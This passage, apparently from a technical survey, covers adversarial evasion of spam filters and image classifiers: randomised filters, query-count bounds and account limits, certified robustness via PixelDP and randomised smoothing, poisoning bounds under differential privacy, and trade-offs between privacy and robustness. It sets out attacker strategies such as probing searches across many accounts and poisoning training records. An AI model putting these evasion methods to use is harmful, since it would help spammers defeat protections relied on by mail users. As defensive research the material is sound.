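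A more sensible scheme trains two filters and picks one at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li prove that if the filters disagree on a share Δ of messages, and the provider uses one of them with probability *p*, the spammer's best copy has an error rate of Δ × min(*p*, 1 − *p*). In their tests on Enron mail, each filter used half of the features. Randomising made the copies less accurate, but this advantage shrank as the provider trained on more data, because both filters became more accurate and so agreed more often.

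For a targeted attack, in which the spammer tailors a message to evade one of the filters, Vorobeychik and Li prove that the provider should choose each filter with equal probability, even if one is much more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the fraction of messages on which the filters disagree. Two filters that are each wrong on 2% of messages can disagree on at most 4%, so the attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Worse filters would disagree more and stop more attacks, but Vorobeychik and Li call it clearly unreasonable to choose them for that reason. If the spammer finds a message that both filters pass, choosing between them at random doesn't help. Against indiscriminate attacks, the provider usually does best to use the more accurate filter every time.

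Some experiments have been more favourable. Huang and colleagues cite tests by Biggio, Fumera and Roli on spam filters built from many classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data or features. Combining the classifiers did not improve accuracy on ordinary mail, but it made the filters significantly more robust to attack. Such results depend on the attack used. In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023) start from the finding that existing attacks were poorly suited to randomised mixtures, and give a new attack with theoretical guarantees for binary linear classifiers. A mixture that withstood the older attacks may therefore have seemed more robust than it was.

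Głuch and Urbanke describe a randomised defence with a provable guarantee. It is related to randomised smoothing, works on top of any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The guaranteed number of queries is roughly the gap between the classes divided by the product of √d and the size of the attacker's change, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, a change a thousandth as large as the gap would take about ten queries, up to a constant. A change a hundredth as large would take about one, which is no protection. Głuch and Urbanke write that a defence of this kind would arguably solve the problem if its guarantee grew exponentially with the number of features, but this one falls far short of that.

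### Filters that learn from the queries

Providers retrain their filters regularly, so the spammer's measurements go out of date. Retraining also gives the spammer a way to influence the filter. Nelson and colleagues ask whether a filter that trains on the spammer's queries will settle on the right boundary, or whether the spammer can mislead it and evade it at the same time. Labelling every query as spam does not solve the problem, because some queries look like legitimate mail, and a filter that learns to block them will block real mail too.

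One well-understood case is an anomaly detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of all the traffic it has ever accepted. An attacker wants to drag the sphere towards a planned attack, but each new point can be at most one radius from the centre, and it moves the average less and less as data accumulate. Huang and colleagues report that the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the centre must move. Starting from 1,000 normal points, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,700 attack points, by five radii about 147,000, and by ten radii 22 million. This protection depends on never discarding old data, which also makes the detector slow to adapt when normal traffic changes.

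A provider can also retrain before any attack happens. In Li and colleagues' method, the provider trains a classifier, works out how each malicious training example could change to evade it, adds the changed versions to the training data, and repeats until no new ones appear. This took 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron mail and images of handwritten digits, the retrained classifiers stayed accurate under simulated attack even when changes carried little penalty for the attacker, while ordinary classifiers did much worse. The proof covers only the kind of attacker the provider simulated, and a real attacker may search better.

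### Making queries expensive

The simplest way to use a bound on queries is to limit how many each account can make. At 100 test messages per account per day, a search that needs 14,000 takes 140 days with one account, or one day with 140 accounts. Nelson and colleagues mention that attackers do open multiple accounts, or slow down their probing to avoid attention. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends mostly on how well the provider can stop people from opening extra accounts.

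Penalising flagged messages makes more sense than counting all messages equally, because ordinary users send few messages that get flagged, while nearly all the messages in a spammer's search are flagged. In the simple multi-line search with 1,000 features and a tolerance of 10%, at most seven of the 14,000 queries go unflagged. If the provider closes an account after ten flagged messages, the search can use up about 1,400 accounts.

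The spammer can adapt by approaching the boundary from the permitted side. Suppose a threshold lies at one of 1,000 possible positions. Repeatedly halving the range finds it in ten queries, but the filter might flag all of them. A spammer who can have only two messages flagged can still find it in 45 queries. The spammer moves towards the boundary in large jumps until the filter flags a message, then in small steps from the last message that got through.

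This saving is limited because Nelson and colleagues' lower bound for filters with a convex flagged region depends only on flagged queries, and extra queries that get through cannot replace them. With 1,000 features, any method that guarantees a near-minimal cost needs at least 1,000 flagged messages in the worst case, or 100 accounts under the ten-message rule. A spammer who needs only an acceptable cost, not a near-minimal one, can avoid this requirement.

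Providers can also look for related queries, such as the near-identical messages of a multi-line search. Huang and colleagues consider it promising to identify such queries and send misleading answers. The provider has to be fairly sure that the queries are part of an attack, because misleading a real user means misfiling their email. A spammer can also check suspicious answers from a new account. Testing the defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it reveals little about how well it would work against one who does. Głuch and Urbanke, reviewing defences against evasion in general, observe that sufficiently strong attackers have broken most defences without proofs, and that those with proofs are often impractical or cover only very small changes.

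## Certified lower bounds on evasion cost, and their link to differential privacy

In 2011, Huang and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed a proven defence against evasion. The theory then covered only the number of queries an attacker needs, which protects a provider only while the filter's weights stay secret. Researchers have since found a guarantee, called a certificate, that holds even if the weights leak. A certificate is a proof, for one model and one input, that no change smaller than some size *R* alters the model's answer. For a flagged message, the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is therefore at least *R*, however many test messages the spammer sends.

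For a linear filter, computing the certificate takes one division. In the earlier example with marks, links and paragraphs, the ideal message scores 4 points above the threshold. Dividing 4 by √21, the length of the weight vector (2, 4, −1), gives the message's L2 distance from the boundary, 0.87.

Neural networks are harder to certify because their decision boundaries have no simple formula. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reviews two kinds of method. Exact methods determine whether any change of a given size alters the answer, but nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either certify that no such change exists or decline, and they sometimes decline when the answer is safe. In 2019, the only approach that worked on networks large enough for ImageNet came from differential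 privacy.

### Pixels in place of records

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) uses differential privacy to defend against evasion by treating a single image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Its defence, PixelDP, adds noise inside the classifier at each prediction. Two images are neighbours if they differ by at most a chosen distance, and the noise makes the classifier's scores (ε, δ)-differentially private for such neighbours.

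A noisy score varies from run to run, so PixelDP averages each label's score over many runs and picks the label with the highest average. The certificate follows in four steps:

1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the definition limits their averages in the same way as it limits probabilities. An average on one image is at most e^ε times the average on its neighbour, plus δ.
2. An attacker can therefore lower the leading label's average to no less than (leader − δ)/e^ε.
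3. The attacker can raise any rival's average to no more than e^ε × rival + δ.
4. The leader stays ahead if leader > e^(2ε) × rival + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Suppose ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01, and the average scores are 0.8 for the top label and 0.2 for the runner-up. The right side is 2.72 × 0.2 + 2.65 × 0.01, or 0.57. Since 0.8 is larger, the prediction is certified. In the worst case, the top label's score falls to 0.48 and the runner-up's rises to 0.34. With the same noise, doubling the size of the input change doubles ε to 1. The right side then exceeds 1, so no top score could satisfy the condition.

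In differential privacy, δ allows for rare but serious privacy failures, whereas here it only makes the condition for certification slightly stricter. The certificate holds without exception if the averages are exact.

The noise can go into the image or a later layer, as long as the designer can bound how much the layers before it amplify a change in the image. Everything after the noise is post-processing and needs no analysis, so the method works on very large networks. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of Google's Inception classifier and then fine-tuned Inception. The combined network correctly classified 60% of test images with predictions certified against changes of up to 0.1 in L2 distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69%.

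A distance of 0.1 is small. An attacker limited to it can change one colour value by about 25 of its 255 steps, or change all 268,203 values in the image by a twentieth of a step each.

The same condition can certify a spam filter with yes-or-no features. Suppose the filter randomizes each word feature as in the coin-toss survey before scoring a message, so that each feature is correct with probability 3/4. Changing one word then corresponds to an ε of ln 3. The filter can certify a spam message against any single change if it flags more than 90% of the noisy versions. Certifying against two changes requires 98.8% and three requires 99.9%, and few filters would be that consistent with a quarter of their features wrong.

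### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues kept the noise but replaced the privacy argument with a sharper one. Their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input and returns the label that an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, is most likely to give. Suppose the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has at most p_B. The smoothed answer is then the same everywhere within a distance of

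R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ gives positions on the standard bell curve, as in the audits of DP-SGD. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the positions are 2.33 and −2.33, and *R* is 1.16.

With only two labels, the proof runs as follows:

1. An attacker moves the input by a distance *r*. The base classifier now sees noise centred on the new point.
2. The base classifier could have any shape, provided that it gives the top label with probability p_A around the old point. The proof looks for the shape that suffers most from the move.
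3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, the worst shape has a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
4. For that shape, the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹.
5. This stays above one half as long as *r* is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger distance from these probabilities alone. PixelDP's condition is much looser. At σ = 0.62, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, it certifies a distance of about 0.15 even with the best ε and δ, while the new formula certifies 0.52. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. It also ranks this kind of worst-case analysis above derivations from differential privacy or Rényi divergence.

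### How much of a test set earns a certificate

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. Correctness is required because a wrong prediction can also be certified. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
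|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the image, so accuracy falls even when nobody attacks.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10, using L1 distance. At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy is 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison, and certification is almost ten times as fast. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around each input and uses that to calculate the effect of the noise. Because the network isn't linear, the figures are guarantees only if the method also bounds the approximation error. The small drop in certified accuracy, from 86.1% to 81.0% as the radius grows sixfold, is suspicious.

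Certificates can also understate robustness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the share of inputs that withstood attack exceeded the certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper interprets this as evidence that its certificates, each based on 200 noisy samples, are conservative. But the attacks were designed against a different model and then applied to the smoothed one. Attacks designed against the smoothed model might close some of the gap, just as better attacks have raised the measured ε of private models.

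### Sampling, dimension and distance

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each input and use a lower confidence limit. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics processor, and each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the certified radius. If every copy gets the same label, the radius is 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000, and a radius of 5σ would require about 24 million.

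Predicting without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the classifier abstain more often with a change slightly smaller than *R*.

The certificates have a weakness in high dimensions that isn't obvious from the radius formula, because the formula doesn't contain the number of pixels. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Moving every value by one step out of 255 is invisible, yet it changes the image by 1.5 in L2 distance, and the table shows that between 19% and 37% of images have a correct certificate that large. Moving every value by eight steps is a change of 12. Certifying that with 100,000 copies would take a σ of at least 3.2, which is enough noise to obscure an image whose values run from 0 to 1.

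Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so an image with four times the width and height can use four times the σ. But changing every pixel by a given amount also produces a change four times as long in the larger image, so the protection per pixel stays about the same.

The distance may also have little to do with the attacker's real costs. Lecuyer and colleagues mention stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. A sticker costs almost nothing, but if it turns 100 black pixels white, it changes the image by 17 in L2 distance, far beyond any radius in the table.

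Each change a spammer makes usually has its own cost, and Lowd and Meek's L1 cost adds these up. An L2 certificate of *R* then guarantees a total cost of at least *R* times the lowest cost per unit of change. In the linear example the lowest unit cost is 1, so the certificate of 0.87 guarantees a cost of at least 0.87, while the true MAC is 2. If adding paragraphs had a unit cost near zero, the guarantee would be near zero too.

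Finite-precision arithmetic can also invalidate a certificate. The exact distance in that example is 0.87287. Software that rounds it to 0.873 issues a false certificate, because a change of 0.8729 can evade the filter. Rounding down solves this for a linear filter. Smoothing needs more than that, because its proof assumes perfect Gaussian noise and a finite-precision generator can't produce every value. As with private statistics, the missing values could reveal where the noise was centred. A base classifier built to exploit this could give different answers for two inputs that the proof treats as almost indistinguishable.

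### Poisoned training records

Differential privacy in its usual form, applied to training records, gives a guarantee against a different attack on the classifier. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, consider an attacker who knows all the training data and the learning algorithm and can change up to *k* records. Only the algorithm's random noise is hidden. The attacker assigns a cost to every model that training might produce, such as its distance from the model the attacker wants. If costs are never negative and training is ε-differentially private, then

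average cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × average cost before

For one changed record, this is the first step of the PixelDP proof, applied to records instead of pixels. Each further record multiplies the bound by e^(−ε), as in group privacy. At ε = 0.1, an attacker must therefore poison at least 7 records to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth.

By the same argument, k poisoned records can multiply an attacker's gains by at most e^(kε). Suppose a filter trained on clean mail would have a 1% chance, over the randomness of training, of letting through a certain spam message. At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, twenty to 7.4%, and 46 to 99%. The bound weakens this quickly because it allows for every poisoned record raising the chance, and an attacker will choose records that do.

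If an attacker controls 1% of 10,000 training messages, or 100 records, the factor is about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit. To keep it below 3, the provider would need an ε of about 0.01, which requires ten times as much noise.

A nonzero δ weakens the bound further. Suppose the cost lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.99. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker controls 93 records.

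Ma and colleagues also attacked classifiers with noise added to the objective or the weights. The attacks worked once they changed enough records, but they did less damage than the theorem allows, so either private training protects better than the theorem guarantees or better attacks exist.

### Whether private training makes a model robust

Differential privacy does not imply a certified lower bound on evasion cost, or vice versa. A fixed rule that flags every message containing "pills" has ε = 0 because it doesn't depend on training data, but one misspelling evades it. A nearest-neighbour classifier does have a certified bound. If the training example closest to an input is at distance *a* and the closest with a different label is at distance *b*, no change smaller than (b − a)/2 alters the input's classification. But the classifier is not differentially private, since publishing it means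 publishing its training records.

Private training could still make models more or less robust in practice, and experimental results conflict. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained networks on MNIST's handwritten digits with DP-SGD, at an ε below 5, and without it. Their attack followed the gradient of the loss in small steps, shifting each pixel by at most 0.1. The private network did much worse under attack, although its accuracy on unaltered images was only 2.6 percentage points lower.

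Networks trained with a high clipping threshold seemed to be an exception. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, attribute such results to gradient masking. Most gradients in these networks were zero and the rest were huge, so an attack that follows gradients gets stuck even when a small change would fool the network. They therefore also used an attack that needs only predicted labels. With changes of up to 1 in L2 distance, it fooled one network with masked gradients on 95.3% of images and the ordinary network on 19.1%. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites this study for a rise from 19% to 95% in membership inference, but the figures measure evasion.

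Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, reached the opposite conclusion on CIFAR-10. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, at ε = 2. The attack shifted each colour value by up to 4/255. The learning rate and clipping threshold don't affect ε, so Bu and Zhang could tune them for accuracy either on unaltered images or under a weaker attack of 2/255.

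| Experiment | Measure | Ordinary training | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues | Accuracy under attack | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| Boenisch and colleagues, clipping threshold 1 | Correctly classified images that withstood the attack | 80.9% | 78.4% |
| Boenisch and colleagues, clipping threshold 10 | Correctly classified images that withstood the attack | 80.9% | 13.1% |
| Bu and Zhang, tuned for accuracy | Accuracy under attack | 16.0% | 0.2% |
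| Bu and Zhang, tuned for robustness | Accuracy under attack | 53.6% | 68.9% |

Tuning affected robustness more than privacy did. Boenisch and colleagues' two private networks have the same noise multiplier, and so the same ε, but one is nearly as robust as the ordinary network and the other barely withstands the attack. Developers usually tune for accuracy, and with that tuning Bu and Zhang's private model was less robust than the ordinary one.

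Their favourable result is also limited. Under the weaker attack, the private and ordinary models tuned for robustness had similar accuracy, at 81.1% and 79.8%. On unaltered images, the private model was less accurate, at 89.7% against 94.3%. The attacks they list for this model all follow gradients, so gradient masking could still make it look more robust than it is. When they trained all the layers of a network on photographs of faces, an attack of size 2/255 cut accuracy to about 1% with or without privacy.

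*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) offers a possible theoretical reason for the disagreement. It analyses small image networks on artificial data, where the noise in DP-SGD makes the networks respond to patterns unrelated to the label, and an attacker can exploit those responses. The damage depends on how strong the useful features are relative to the noise. Pretraining can supply strong features, as it probably did for Bu and Zhang, but Xu and Chen show that it helps less the more the public data differ from the private data.

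### Whether robust training leaks more

The standard practical defence against evasion is adversarial training, which teaches the model to classify altered examples correctly, as Li and colleagues' retraining method does. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six defences of this general kind in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, and all six made membership inference easier.

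Their first attack is essentially the loss threshold, applied to the model's confidence in the correct label. In the second, the attacker alters the image to try to fool the model, then checks how confident the model still is in the correct label. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the best attack was right 57.4% of the time on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 75.7% of the time on an adversarially trained one. On a collection of face photographs, the corresponding figures were 55.9% and 68.8%.

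The leak arises because the robustness doesn't carry over to new images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attack on 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. Guessing that an image was in the training set whenever the network withstands an attack on it would be right 74.7% of the time. Adversarial training forces the network to give the same answer for all inputs near each training example, which gives that example more influence over the weights.

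Three of the six defences use provable bounds during training, and one of these caused the largest increase on the face photographs. A method that produces certificates can therefore be worse for privacy than one that doesn't. But Song and colleagues report the attack's average accuracy, which doesn't show how many members an attacker could identify with confidence. Tursynbek and colleagues also cite a proof by Hayes that adversarial training can raise or lower the leak, depending on the size of the training set and the size of the changes the training defends against.

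### Training for both

A provider can have both guarantees by smoothing a privately trained classifier. Smoothing uses only the finished weights and the new input, so it is post-processing and leaves ε unchanged. Cohen and colleagues' certificate holds for any base classifier, including one trained privately.

Combining robustness with privacy lowers accuracy. A base classifier has to recognise noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues add noise to the training images. Doing this inside DP-SGD uses no extra privacy budget if each record contributes one noisy copy per batch, but the model must then learn a harder task from noisier gradients. Adversarial training is harder to combine with DP-SGD because it can make several altered copies of a record, and the clipping must limit their combined effect. Bu and Zhang did this for a single layer. At ε = 2, their model was 75.6% accurate under the 4/255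 attack, compared with 83.1% for adversarial training without privacy.

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) combines all three techniques. It trains a model privately on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples, then checks each prediction with a PixelDP certificate that has its own ε and δ. Private training may also make robustness harder to certify. Xu and Chen cite 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, who found that DP-SGD makes the loss less smooth and that private models need specially adapted smoothing to recover certified robustness.
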